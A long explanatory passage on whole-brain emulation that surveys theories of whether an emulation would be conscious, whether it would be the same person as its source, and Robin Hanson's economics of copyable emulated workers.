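Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, also conflicts with premise 3, but for a more precise reason. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on how strongly its physical parts influence one another as a whole. Researchers measure this with Φ (phi). They work out how the system's present state limits its possible past and future states, then find the division of the system that loses the least of this influence. Φ is the amount lost. A heap of sand has a Φ near zero because its grains have almost no effect on one another.

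Chandaria and colleagues describe an example by Findlay and others in which four units, each either on or off, influence one another in loops and have a Φ of 391.25. A computer with 117 units produces the same outputs through a different physical process, in which signals travel mostly one way, and its Φ is less than 6.

Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, conclude that computers would remain unconscious even if they simulated a brain's activity in extraordinary detail. An ordinary computer stores the state of the simulated neurons in memory and fetches a little of it at a time, so its physical circuits do not influence one another as the neurons do, whatever software the computer runs. However, they think a silicon brain with nearly the same physical causal structure as a human one would be conscious as people are.

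Supporters of Tononi's theory and Chalmers could agree that the patient with a chip for every neuron is conscious, if the chips influence one another as the neurons did. They disagree about a further case, in which Chalmers imagines little people doing the neurons' jobs, then gradually taking on more than one job each and keeping written records, until a single worker does everything. That is roughly how an ordinary computer would run an emulation. Chalmers thinks experience would survive, for the same reason as in the chip case. Tononi's theory implies that it would disappear while the emulated person went on describing it. Supporters of the theory can accept this, because they think experience can change while behaviour stays the same. They also accept that experience can change suddenly, and predict that if someone gradually weakened the fibres joining the two halves of a brain, one experience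 would at some point split into two.

Kanai and Ma question how supporters of integrated information theory choose a computer's parts. Supporters usually calculate Φ for transistors, but they could treat patterns spread across many transistors as units. The theory also allows consciousness at only one scale, the one with the highest Φ. Without that rule, an emulation might be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons, regardless of its transistors' Φ.

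Critics say that the theory is untestable. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of the theory, calls that claim "baloney" and points to experiments that favour the back of the brain over the prefrontal cortex as the seat of consciousness. Such results could support the theory's account of living brains without showing whether it holds for computers, because every brain that scientists have tested has both the right organisation and the right physical structure.

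### Living bodies

Other theorists think a brain's organisation is not enough for consciousness without a living body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the brain constantly predicts the state of the heart, blood sugar and other organs so that it can keep the body alive. In his view, feelings such as hunger and fear are how we experience these predictions, and they guide the body back to safety. Michael Timothy Bennett and colleagues similarly argue that things can feel good or bad only to a system that might stop existing.

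An emulated person would need at least a simulated body, but nothing real would depend on that body. If its simulated blood sugar fell too low, the computer would keep running, because it gets its electricity from a power station. Engineers could make the danger real by giving the emulation a robot body that shut down permanently if it failed to find power. Seth might still object that the emulated brain, unlike a living one, does not have to rebuild its own cells.

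The best evidence for biological views is that every creature we confidently consider conscious is alive. But all those creatures also have nervous systems that process information, so this does not show which feature matters. Hospital patients can remain fully conscious while machines breathe for them, filter their blood and feed them. Consciousness evidently doesn't require the brain to do all the work of keeping the body alive, though the patients' cells still maintain themselves. Kanai and Ma argue that supporters of biological views should say exactly what living tissue contributes. An emulation might include that contribution if it is a kind of control, but not if it is metabolism itself, which no program could supply.

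### What could count as evidence

Asking an emulated person whether they are conscious would reveal very little, because a faithful emulation of someone who says they are conscious would say so too, whether or not it felt anything. Similarly, one respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work in brain and body preservation, observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic "by definition".

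The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a chip test, which turns the gradual-replacement story into an experiment. Surgeons would replace parts of a volunteer's brain with chips and ask whether any experience had gone missing. If the chips worked perfectly, the volunteer would report no change even if they had lost some experience. A reported loss might be caused by a badly designed chip, so it would not show that silicon cannot support experience. Chalmers admits that the experiment would not prove anything, but expects that its subjects would become even more convinced that experience depends on organisation.

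Schneider also proposed keeping an AI away from human writing about consciousness and then seeing whether it came up with ideas such as a soul or life after death. An emulation of an adult would remember those ideas from its source's life. Researchers could in theory emulate newborn babies and raise them without any mention of consciousness, but accurate emulations would come up with the same ideas as human children raised in the same way. An accurate emulation would pass every behavioural test that its source could pass, so such tests can only show how accurate it is.

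Measures of brain activity might not settle whether an emulated brain is conscious. In one test, doctors send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response, which is widespread and complex in conscious people but local or uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers could do the same to an emulation by changing the values that represent some of its neurons. A local or uniform response would be a warning that the emulation was in something like a coma. A widespread and complex response would show that the simulated brain was active in the way a conscious brain is, but supporters of integrated information theory would reply that the test had measured the software instead of the hardware.

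Building emulations would still provide some evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom expected success to support the idea that the same mind can exist in different materials. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that persistent failure would also be informative. If carefully built emulations never produced coherent thought, the models would probably be missing something essential about the brain. If emulations talked and reasoned like the people they were copied from, premise 2 would look much stronger, though premises 1 and 3 would remain in dispute.

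Chandaria and colleagues handle this uncertainty by combining the theories. They multiply someone's confidence in each type of theory by the probability that a system has what the theory requires, then add up the results. Suppose someone puts 50% on the view that the right computation is enough, 20% on integrated information theory and 30% on biological views. Suppose they also think an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer has a 95% chance of being conscious if the first view is right, 1% if the second is and 5% if the third is. The total is about 49%. With the same estimates, someone who put 20% on computation, 20% on integrated information theory and 60% on biology would get about 22%. These inputs are invented, but they show why people would disagree about how to treat even a perfect copy. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their model to today's chatbots, different assumptions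 gave answers from below 1% to roughly 80%.

### One device for each neuron

Engineers might instead build a physical device for each neuron and connect the devices as the neurons were connected. On some views, this would change whether the emulated brain is conscious.

| View | Accurate emulation on an ordinary computer | One physical device per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The right computation is enough | Conscious | Conscious |
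| Searle | Not conscious just because it runs the program | Conscious if the devices share the brain's relevant physical powers |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a person is | Conscious if the devices influence one another as neurons do |
| Seth's biological view | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious, unless the hardware has to keep itself alive |
| Jaeger | Not conscious | Not conscious with present materials |

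The biggest change is for integrated information theory. If the first person in the example above gave the new hardware a 90% chance of being conscious on that theory, and kept the other estimates the same, their total would rise from 49% to 67%.

Existing brain-inspired chips probably don't meet the theory's conditions. Intel's Hala Point has about 140,000 processing cores, each of which updates roughly 8,000 neurons in turn on the same circuits, much as an ordinary computer would. A machine that clearly met the conditions might need a separate device for every neuron and a physical connection for every synapse. Each device would also have to change with use as its neuron would have, or the machine would have the same problem with plasticity as an inaccurate program.

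## Whether an emulated person would be the same person

Whether an accurate, conscious emulation would be the same person as its source depends on what "the same" means. Two new coins from one mint are qualitatively the same, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two coins. An old man is numerically the same as the baby he once was, meaning they are one person, although they are hardly alike. An accurate emulation would be qualitatively very like its source and would remember the source's childhood. Anyone thinking of having their brain scanned will also want to know whether the emulation would be numerically the same person, so that they would wake up in the computer, or whether they would die and leave someone similar behind.

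In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) argues that someone exactly like you is not necessarily you. If he had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule and had the same conscious states, and someone killed him but spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So even if functionalism is true and emulations are conscious, uploading might not be a way to survive.

### Six test cases

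In each of these imaginary cases, a woman called Ruth is the source person.

- One run: a destructive scan records Ruth's brain, and one computer runs the emulation.
- Source left alive: a harmless scan, which no known method allows, records her brain. A computer runs the emulation while Ruth goes home.
- Two runs: a destructive scan records her brain, and two computers run separate emulations from it.
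- Gradual replacement: over several years, surgeons replace her neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, and the rest of her body lives on.
- Old backup: a harmless scan records Ruth at 40. She dies at 50, and technicians then run the scan.
- Altered copy: a destructive scan has small errors, so the emulated woman is a little less patient than Ruth and a little fonder of gambling.

### Three theories of survival

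On the psychological view, a person survives as long as their mental life stays connected over time. In the 17th century John Locke tied identity to memory. Thomas Reid objected with the example of a general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten his boyhood, which the officer remembered. If memory determines identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Modern versions avoid this contradiction by relying on psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit required each link in the chain to preserve at least half as many direct connections as most people keep from one day to the next.

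Supporters disagree about what has to cause these connections. On the narrow version, the same brain, or whatever hardware it has gradually become, has to carry them. On the wide version, any cause will do, including a scan. Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that this distinction matters a great deal for uploading. Most supporters also rule out branching, so that nobody can continue as two people at once.

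Eric Olson defends the biological view, on which people are human animals and last as long as the animal stays alive. The animal sitting in Ruth's chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth were something other than that animal, two beings would be thinking each of her thoughts. But brain transplants are a problem for this view. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into a new body, most people would say she went with it, whereas on the standard biological view she would stay behind as the body without a brain, if it were still alive.

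In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed the closest-continuer view, on which a later person is Ruth if they grew out of her, resemble her closely enough and have no equally close or closer rival. The table gives the results for all three theories, taking the psychological view in its wide form with the ban on branching.

| Case | Psychological | Biological | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Ruth survives | Ruth dies | Ruth survives |
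| Source left alive | Neither woman is Ruth | Ruth is the woman who goes home | Ruth is the woman who goes home |
| Two runs | Neither is Ruth | Ruth dies | Neither is Ruth, because they tie |
| Gradual replacement | Ruth survives | Ruth survives while her body lives | Ruth survives |
| Old backup | Ruth at 50 dies | Ruth dies | Disputed |
| Altered copy | Ruth survives if the change is small | Ruth dies | Ruth survives if the copy is close enough |

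On the psychological view, Ruth would stop existing after a harmless scan because a computer started up in the next room, which is hard to believe. The narrow version of the view avoids this result because only the woman who goes home still has Ruth's brain, but it also implies that no emulation would be Ruth.

Someone who loses ten years of memories in an accident is still the same person, and their mind comes from the mind they had just before the accident. Ruth's old backup also lacks only ten years of memories, but nothing she thought or did after 40 affected it. The emulated woman continues the life Ruth had at 40, and Ruth at 50 has no good reason to expect to wake up as her. The emulation might still count as Ruth's closest continuer, since her death leaves no rival.

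### The branching argument

Running two emulations of Ruth, Ruth A and Ruth B, creates a problem for anyone who thinks she survives when only one is run.

1. If only one computer ran the scan, the emulated woman would be Ruth.
2. Whether Ruth A is Ruth cannot depend on what a second computer does somewhere else.
3. So when both computers run, Ruth A is Ruth, and by the same reasoning Ruth B is Ruth.
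4. If Ruth A and Ruth B are both Ruth, they are one and the same person.
5. Ruth A and Ruth B are two people. One could learn Greek while the other didn't, and someone could delete one while the other carried on.

These statements cannot all be true. Olson would reject premise 1. Supporters of the closest-continuer view and anyone else who accepts the ban on branching reject premise 2, but they have to accept strange results. For example, if engineers started Ruth A on Monday and Ruth B on Friday, Ruth would survive until Friday and then cease to exist, although nothing had changed inside Ruth A's computer. The philosopher David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along, who shared one body and one life until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before a fork.

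Parfit accepted that neither woman would be Ruth, but thought this did not matter. Ruth A has the same memories, character and intentions whether or not Ruth B exists, and they come from Ruth in the same way. When Ruth B does not exist, that relationship contains everything people care about in ordinary survival. It must therefore still do so when Ruth B exists, even though Ruth A is no longer Ruth. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, rather than identity. He called this Relation R, and it can hold between one person and two successors. On this view, Ruth should regard two runs as roughly as good as ordinary survival.

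People who think a scan kills will reject the claim that a single run contains everything that matters. Parfit's best-known example therefore used surgery. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and everybody agrees that the patient survives. If they could put each hemisphere into a different body, two successors would each have part of the original brain. This example also challenges the narrow psychological view, although Olson can reply that a detached hemisphere is not an animal.

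Another objection concerns whether Ruth should expect to feel pain if she learns before the scan that someone will torture Ruth A and leave Ruth B in peace. Parfit thought there might be no further fact to discover once Ruth knew what would happen to each woman. Many people find that very hard to accept about their own pain. Mark Johnston objected to letting such a strange case change ordinary attitudes. In his view, people might reasonably care about identity in every normal situation and extend the same concern to both successors if they ever split.

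Chalmers raises a practical problem. If Ruth survives equally well as the woman who goes home and as an emulation, it is unclear why only one of them should keep her house and friends.

### Sudden copying and gradual replacement

Chalmers also sets out two arguments about destructive uploading that lead to opposite conclusions. The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that does not harm Ruth. The emulated woman is then not Ruth, because Ruth is the woman who goes home. Destroying Ruth's brain should not turn somebody else into her, so a destructive scan kills her. Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply is that Ruth branches in the harmless case and survives as both women.

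The optimistic argument starts with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Ruth's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills her, and if none does, she is still there at the end. If replacing 1% seems potentially fatal, the surgeons could replace smaller pieces, down to a single neuron, and people lose neurons without dying. The surgeons could then work faster, finishing in hours, then in seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. If Ruth survives the slow version, it is hard to see why she would not survive the instant one.

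Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement matter. The Ship of Theseus may remain the same ship as its planks are replaced, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism and would be happy to undergo gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before accepting a destructive scan.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue that uploading would probably kill the person, no matter how gradually surgeons did it. They think an object continues to exist by following a continuous path through space and time. A person who jumped from a brain to a computer would not follow such a path, and they call this kind of motion "oddly discontinuous".

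Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement involves spatial jumps, as scan-and-copy does. Each chip would sit 10 to 100 micrometres from the centre of the neuron it replaced, which adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres over 86 billion neurons. The process would also be fast, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second. They see no sensible distance or rate at which survival would become death, especially if every method built an identical artificial brain. They conclude that either both methods preserve a person or neither does.

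The total distance proves little, since if a thousand people each step one metre to the left, none of them has travelled a kilometre. The lack of a sharp boundary does not show that two extremes are alike either, because bald and hairy men differ even though no particular number of hairs separates them. Wiley and Koene anticipate this reply and point out that everyone already agrees that bald and hairy men differ, whereas the question here is whether the two ways of uploading differ at all. That is fair, so pessimists still have to identify a difference.

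Weber distinguishes gradual replacement from reassembly by what causes an object's later states. On this view, an object lasts partly because its earlier states cause its later ones from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone later reassembled all its matter in the same arrangement, Weber thinks the result would be a replica, because the statue would not have caused its own later existence. In gradual replacement, the old parts are the main cause of the object's next state at each stage, and the new parts are integrated and become old parts in turn.

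Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part is replaced per unit, 97% of the parts are old ones at any moment once the process is under way. Replacing five per unit lowers this to 85%, and replacing ten to 70%. The share of old parts is 1 − c/T, where c is the time a part takes to settle in and T is the time taken to replace them all. If a chip took one minute to settle in, the share would be 99.9% for a whole brain replaced in a day and 98% for one replaced in an hour. If surgeons replaced everything at once, the share would be zero, as with a scan.

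This gives people a reason to prefer gradual replacement, and Weber claims no more than that. But the settling-in time is hard to specify, since a perfect chip would perform its neuron's function from the first spike. The argument also works only if people persist over time in the same way as statues and ships. Someone who holds the wide psychological view can agree that the hardware is new but deny that this matters.

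Wang (2026) argues that uploading fails whether or not the emulation is conscious. If it is not, there is no point in continuing as an emulation, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The second point depends on Wang's claim that consciousness is tied to the particular physical system that produces it, so its structure cannot be transferred elsewhere. Optimists about uploading would need to reject that claim, as functionalists already do.

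### The case for branching identity

Some supporters of uploading reject premise 4 of the branching argument and hold that Ruth A and Ruth B could both be Ruth without being each other. The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo defended this view in 2014, calling it psychological branching identity. On his definition, a person's consciousness continues in anyone who receives at least half of their psychological structure. Ruth would therefore survive in both women after two runs. After a harmless scan, she would survive in both the emulation and the woman who goes home. Cerullo left aside emulations that start at different times, so his final definition does not settle the case of the old backup.

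Cerullo's main evidence comes from patients whose surgeons have cut most of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In some tests each half seems to act by itself, and he takes this to show that one consciousness has become two. But researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two.

Cerullo also adapts Chalmers's argument about switching between neurons and chips. Suppose only the biological brain can preserve Ruth's identity, and engineers switch her between neurons and chips every 30 milliseconds, less than the briefest moment a person can experience. Ruth would end and someone new would begin in the middle of a single experience. Cerullo thinks the newcomer would realise that the last few seconds had happened to somebody else, yet could never say so. That last claim is unconvincing. The newcomer would presumably feel that she had been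 there all along, because she would have Ruth's memories of those seconds and the same brain organisation.

Wiley (2023) argues in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* that people should ask which earlier person they used to be, rather than who they will become, because memories are only of the past. On this account, both the woman who goes home and the emulated woman used to be Ruth. Identity runs only from later people to earlier ones, so two people can share a past without being the same person.

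Many people feel certain that they would stay behind in their own body after a harmless scan. Wiley replies that they have already decided which of the two people to call "you". He also suggests testing the feeling by giving the emulated woman a view of the scanning room exactly like the one Ruth had before. The biological woman would wear a virtual-reality headset that suddenly showed her somewhere else. She would then feel that she had moved, while the emulated woman would feel that she had stayed put, so a feeling of staying in one place cannot show which of them is Ruth.

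Wiley compares a person to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which remains one symphony however many orchestras play it. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would require a person to be something like this, but sees that as a problem. If a mind can be transmitted, it must be abstract, like the text of a book, whereas the leading theories of identity treat it as a particular thing in the world. The comparison also fails because Ruth changes with every new memory, while a symphony never changes. Wiley accepts that the two women become different patterns as soon as their experiences differ, so it is their shared history that still connects each of them to Ruth.

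Looking only backwards does not much help someone making a choice. Suppose a harmless scan records Ruth on Monday and a disease kills her on Friday. By Wiley's account, one branch of Ruth has got what she wanted. But the woman in the hospital bed still dies on Friday, and knowing about the emulation may not make her much less afraid. A destructive scan would spare her those four days, but it is not obvious that it would give her anything else. The intuition that copying Ruth does not save her is the strongest one against uploading, and branching identity does not remove it. Parfit and Cerullo agree that both successors would carry on Ruth's mental life, and they disagree largely about whether to call that identity.

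### What people say about such cases

Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Their theories of identity made a large difference:

| Theory of identity | Survival | Death |
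|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Identity is a further fact, such as having the same soul | 33% | 47% |

A larger survey in 2020 also included a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. About 1,000 philosophers answered, of whom 54% chose death, 27.5% chose survival and the rest gave other answers. They were less pessimistic about the teletransporter, which 40% called death and 35% survival. Some of the difference probably comes from doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious, since the question did not specify that it would be. Only a third of respondents to another question in the survey favoured functionalism about consciousness.

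Experiments with other people are harder to interpret, because "the same person" is ambiguous. Friends may say that a man is not the same person since his divorce without thinking that anyone has died. *One—But Not the Same* warns that even philosophy students confuse the two meanings after a teacher has explained them. Protzko and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem by asking who inherits a person's obligations when mind and body are separated, for instance after a brain transplant. Some participants thought that the obligations followed the mind, some that they followed the body, and others that they were divided between the two.

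Earlier experiments had suggested that people can think of one person as several individuals at once, as branching identity requires. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, found that most participants chose a single individual when they had any reason to prefer one. That is closer to Nozick's view than to Cerullo's. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that none of the factors varied in its experiments changed people's judgements, and suggests that people think survival requires very little.

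However, moral character seems to matter a lot. In an experiment using stories about body swaps, participants put great weight on whether someone's moral character had continued. If that carries over to uploading, Ruth's friends might forgive an emulation with gaps in its memory more easily than one that had become cruel. This makes errors in plasticity and neuromodulation more worrying.

None of these surveys can show whether uploading preserves a person, and opinion would probably shift if uploading became common. Chalmers expects that people would come to see gradual uploading as survival once their friends had gone through it and seemed unchanged. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) goes further and treats identity as partly a social construction. Social agreement could decide who keeps Ruth's house, but it would do little to reassure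 Ruth that she would survive.

### Whether to accept a destructive scan

Someone who is unsure about these questions may still have to choose. Suppose they give a 49% chance that an accurate emulation would be conscious, like the first person in the earlier example, and a 40% chance that a conscious emulation would be them. Suppose they also accept the median neuroscientist's estimate of a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could in theory support an emulation with its long-term memories. Multiplying these gives about an 8% chance that the emulation would be conscious and would be them, even if somebody is certain to build it.

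A healthy person who cares only about survival and expects to live another 40 years should refuse to upload unless life as an emulation would be worth more than 500 ordinary years. Someone with two weeks to live would need it to be worth only about six months. Someone uploaded after death gives up no remaining life, only the money and whatever else they wanted done with their body. Being near death can therefore change whether uploading is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the theories that favour uploading more likely.

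The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that uploading would be irrational for healthy people. By the time it was possible, medicine would probably offer long and healthy lives to those who refused, so they would risk a great deal to gain little. The argument is much weaker for a patient whom medicine cannot help. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines such a patient, mortally wounded in a car crash, who must choose between a brain scan, with the emulation controlling a new body, and a dangerous transplant of the brain itself. Taveira favours the scan. If the scan were certain to work technically, a patient who thought there was a 40% chance that the emulation would be them should take the transplant if its chance of success was above 40%.

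These sums leave out the chance of a bad life. An emulated person might wake up confused or miserable, or belong to an owner who would not let them stop. If half of the possible lives were as bad as the other half were good, the expected benefit would be zero, however long the lives lasted. Ruth would have more to fear if uploading preserved her identity, because she would suffer herself. If it did not, she would still have caused someone else to suffer.

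The sums also depend on the assumption that an emulation is worthless to Ruth unless it is her. Many people care about what happens after their death, and Ruth might want someone with her memories to finish her book or look after her son. On Parfit's view, an emulation would give her nearly everything that matters in survival.

In the 2010 essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation imagines people in 2110 looking back sadly on grandparents who died because they could not accept that they were physical machines. Hayworth may be right about what people will believe, but their belief would be weak evidence that an emulation is the same person, for the same reason that an emulated person's claim to be conscious is weak evidence of consciousness.

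People who want their brains stored already have to take a side on what survival requires, even if they don't realise it. Storing a brain fixed with aldehydes, which nobody expects to work again, makes sense if the wide psychological view is right. But Chalmers suggests that reviving a frozen brain would be like waking someone from a long coma. Someone who thinks that survival requires the same brain might prefer to have theirs frozen without fixative, even if that damaged more of the synapses that hold their memories.

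## Work and wages when workers can be copied

An employer would only need to know whether an emulated person could do the job, not whether they were conscious or the same person as their source. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in detail what might happen if emulated people could do human jobs. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) and his book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) both assume that emulated people, or "ems", arrive before any AI of comparable ability. AI is now ahead of brain emulation, which makes that assumption very doubtful, but much of the reasoning applies to any worker that a company can copy.

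### How copying pushes wages down

Hanson imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The lawyer would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. If she is indifferent to having a copy around, she might agree as long as the copy's life would be worth living. That depends largely on whether the copy could earn enough to pay for her computer and a tolerable standard of living. The copy already knows contract law, so she can start work at once. If wages are high enough, the lawyer might agree even if the copy has to take out a loan to buy her own computer.

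The offer is still attractive after the first copy starts work, so the lawyer keeps accepting it until competition from the copies pushes wages down to the lowest she would work for. Lawyers who refuse to make copies still have to compete with hers. Wages fall this far even if only a few people think as she does, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages high. Many lawyers then lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than before, and a large share of those still working are copies of one woman. Copies can also enter trades that no emulated person has learned. If wages would cover the cost of both training and running a copy, someone can lend the money for it to learn the trade.

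Suppose a million lawyers earn $200 an hour, running an emulated lawyer costs $20 an hour, and clients buy twice as much legal work whenever its price halves. Wages fall to $20 once the supply of lawyers has grown tenfold. Clients then get ten times as much legal work for the same total spending, but a living lawyer earns a tenth of what she did before and has to leave the trade if she cannot live on that.

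Wages would not have to fall to the running cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to be no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned 1,000 competing workers and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In the example, that means up to $80 an hour.

### Eleven halvings

None of this could happen at today's estimated cost of $40,000 an hour. Reaching $20 an hour requires a 2,000-fold fall in cost. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* found that the price of computing power had fallen about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter of a century. At that rate, reaching $20 would take about 13 years. But the main limit on emulating a brain is memory. If costs fell only 1.6-fold every two years, in line with the growth in memory speeds, it would take about 32 years.

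Electricity is a separate obstacle. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use up to 14 megawatts, which costs $700 an hour at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chips were free, they would have to be 35 times more energy-efficient to bring the power bill down to $20 an hour.

Copying would affect the best-paid work first. An emulated expert could undercut a living one who charges $200 an hour once the hourly cost of emulation had halved about eight times. Running at five times human speed might also lower the starting cost to $8,000 per hour of work. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more optimistic. In *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, the median of 41 forecasts was about $5,300 for an hour of the first emulated person's experience, but forecasts ranged from $90 to $236,000.

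### Why output grows while wages fall

Investors today can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A common textbook formula is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling K alone raises output by 26%, while doubling both K and L doubles output. If factories could build the computers that run emulated workers, labour could grow as fast as capital, and growth need not slow down.

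Hanson bases his growth rate on two rough estimates. The first is that a machine shop takes about one to three months to produce as much machinery as it contains. The second is that growth sped up enormously when people moved from foraging to farming and again from farming to industry, and a third jump of the same size would make the economy double every week to every month. He settles on a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy 4,096 times as large after a year.

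Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, thinks Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month is absurd. Caplan (2016) argued that growth would be slowed by planning rules, hostile governments, scarce natural resources and any task that emulated workers did badly. He would be amazed if emulation even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have raised the same objections before farming and industry, and that a city or country that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million.

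Copying workers would probably speed up economic growth by removing one bottleneck, but growth would then be limited by whichever remaining input grows most slowly. A population of emulated people cannot double in a month unless the supply of chips does too, and a chip factory takes years to build. This reasoning supports much faster growth, but not any particular rate.

If workers could be copied, most people's main asset, their ability to work, would lose most of its value, while shares, land and patents would gain. If investments really did double every month, $100,000 would grow to about $410 million in a year. Someone with no investments and no wages would have nothing unless others gave it to them. In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify, perhaps by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. Hanson thought governments should tax copies and compensate the losers instead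 of banning copying, because the gains would be large enough to make almost everyone better off. Hanson admitted that governments often fail to strike such bargains.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's review, asked what the emulated people would produce and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Such an economy could therefore grow thousands of times larger by adding more workers, without making any of them richer.

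### Short lives, fast minds and hot cities

In the book, Hanson also expects most pay to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. He calls the copies of one person a clan, and expects typical members to be about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. They would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced.

Emulated people would leave most of the work to "spurs", copies they make for one task that end or retire when they finish it. A worker who runs all day but works for 8 to 12 hours costs two to three times as much per hour of work as a copy who only works. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of a surgeon who has one good night's sleep. Her employer saves a copy of her as she wakes, runs it until it tires, deletes it and starts again from the saved copy, but she never learns from her operations.

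Hanson assumes that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, so an hour of experience costs about the same whether it passes in an hour or in a few seconds. Managers would run fast to coordinate more people, and workers who control machines would match the speed of the machines. The typical speed would be about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a tenth of a second of experience takes a ten-thousandth of a second, and light travels 30 kilometres in that time. Because a message and its reply make a round trip, two people could talk without a noticeable delay only if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. People would therefore crowd their computers together in cities, and Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half of each city.

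| Prediction | What it depends on | How well the economics supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of running a copy | Cheap hardware, free copying and competing clans | Strongly |
| A few people supply most workers | Lasting differences in skill | Well, but the figure of 1,000 is a guess |
| Short-lived copies do most work | Copies that accept being ended | Well for tasks that need no memory of the last one |
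| Most people run at 1,000 times human speed | Cost proportional to speed | Weakly |
| Dense cities built around cooling | Very high speeds | Only if the speeds are right |
| Workers tend to be married and religious | Traits of productive people today | A guess |

The speed prediction conflicts with the estimates above, which put the practical limit at about five times human speed. At that speed, two emulated people could talk across 3,000 kilometres without a noticeable delay, so they would have little reason to crowd together. Operators would still want cheap power and cooling, but could spread their data centres over a continent.

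### Whether the workers would be willing

Hanson's scenario needs very few volunteers. Even if 99.99% of the world's eight billion people refused a destructive scan, 800,000 would accept. Any shortage would be of people who are both exceptional and willing. If one person in a million is good enough and one in a thousand of those agrees, only eight remain. Their copies might still take over several occupations, but eight clans of copies could agree to keep their prices up much more easily than 1,000 could.

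More people might agree to upload as uploading became familiar. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how this might happen in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*. Adventurous rich people and the terminally ill go first. Then companies offer jobs only to people who will upload, because their other staff already run at digital speed, and friends and relatives follow. By the end, people who would rather keep their bodies have to choose between uploading and being left behind, so if they agree to upload, their consent is weak.

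Laws could undermine the argument more easily than reluctance could. The book mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation, but a minimum wage for emulated people, or a limit on the number of copies, would keep wages above the running cost wherever governments could enforce it. Hanson replies that without a worldwide agreement, copying would move to a more permissive country. Computers would also get cheaper during any delay, so the first people uploaded could make far more copies before anyone else caught up. But as long as each emulated person needs tens of thousands of chips, governments could find them fairly easily.

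Whether a spur would accept its end depends partly on the theories of identity discussed earlier. Hanson compares that end to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the rest of the clan remembers everything up to the moment of copying. The comparison may be about right on Parfit's view, but if a person goes wherever their particular running brain goes, the spur is about to die.

In Karnofsky's second sketch, someone orders a temporary copy to help with a report, goes to sleep and wakes up as the copy. "I didn't want to BE the copy!" they protest to the original over a video call. The original offers three choices: write half the report and then stop existing, write it and retire to a slow-running community, or stay at normal speed but never make a temporary copy again. Agreeing the day before does not settle the matter, because the person who agreed was imagining life as the original.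 Careful companies would test for this reaction, and people who minded being the copy would stop making temporary copies.

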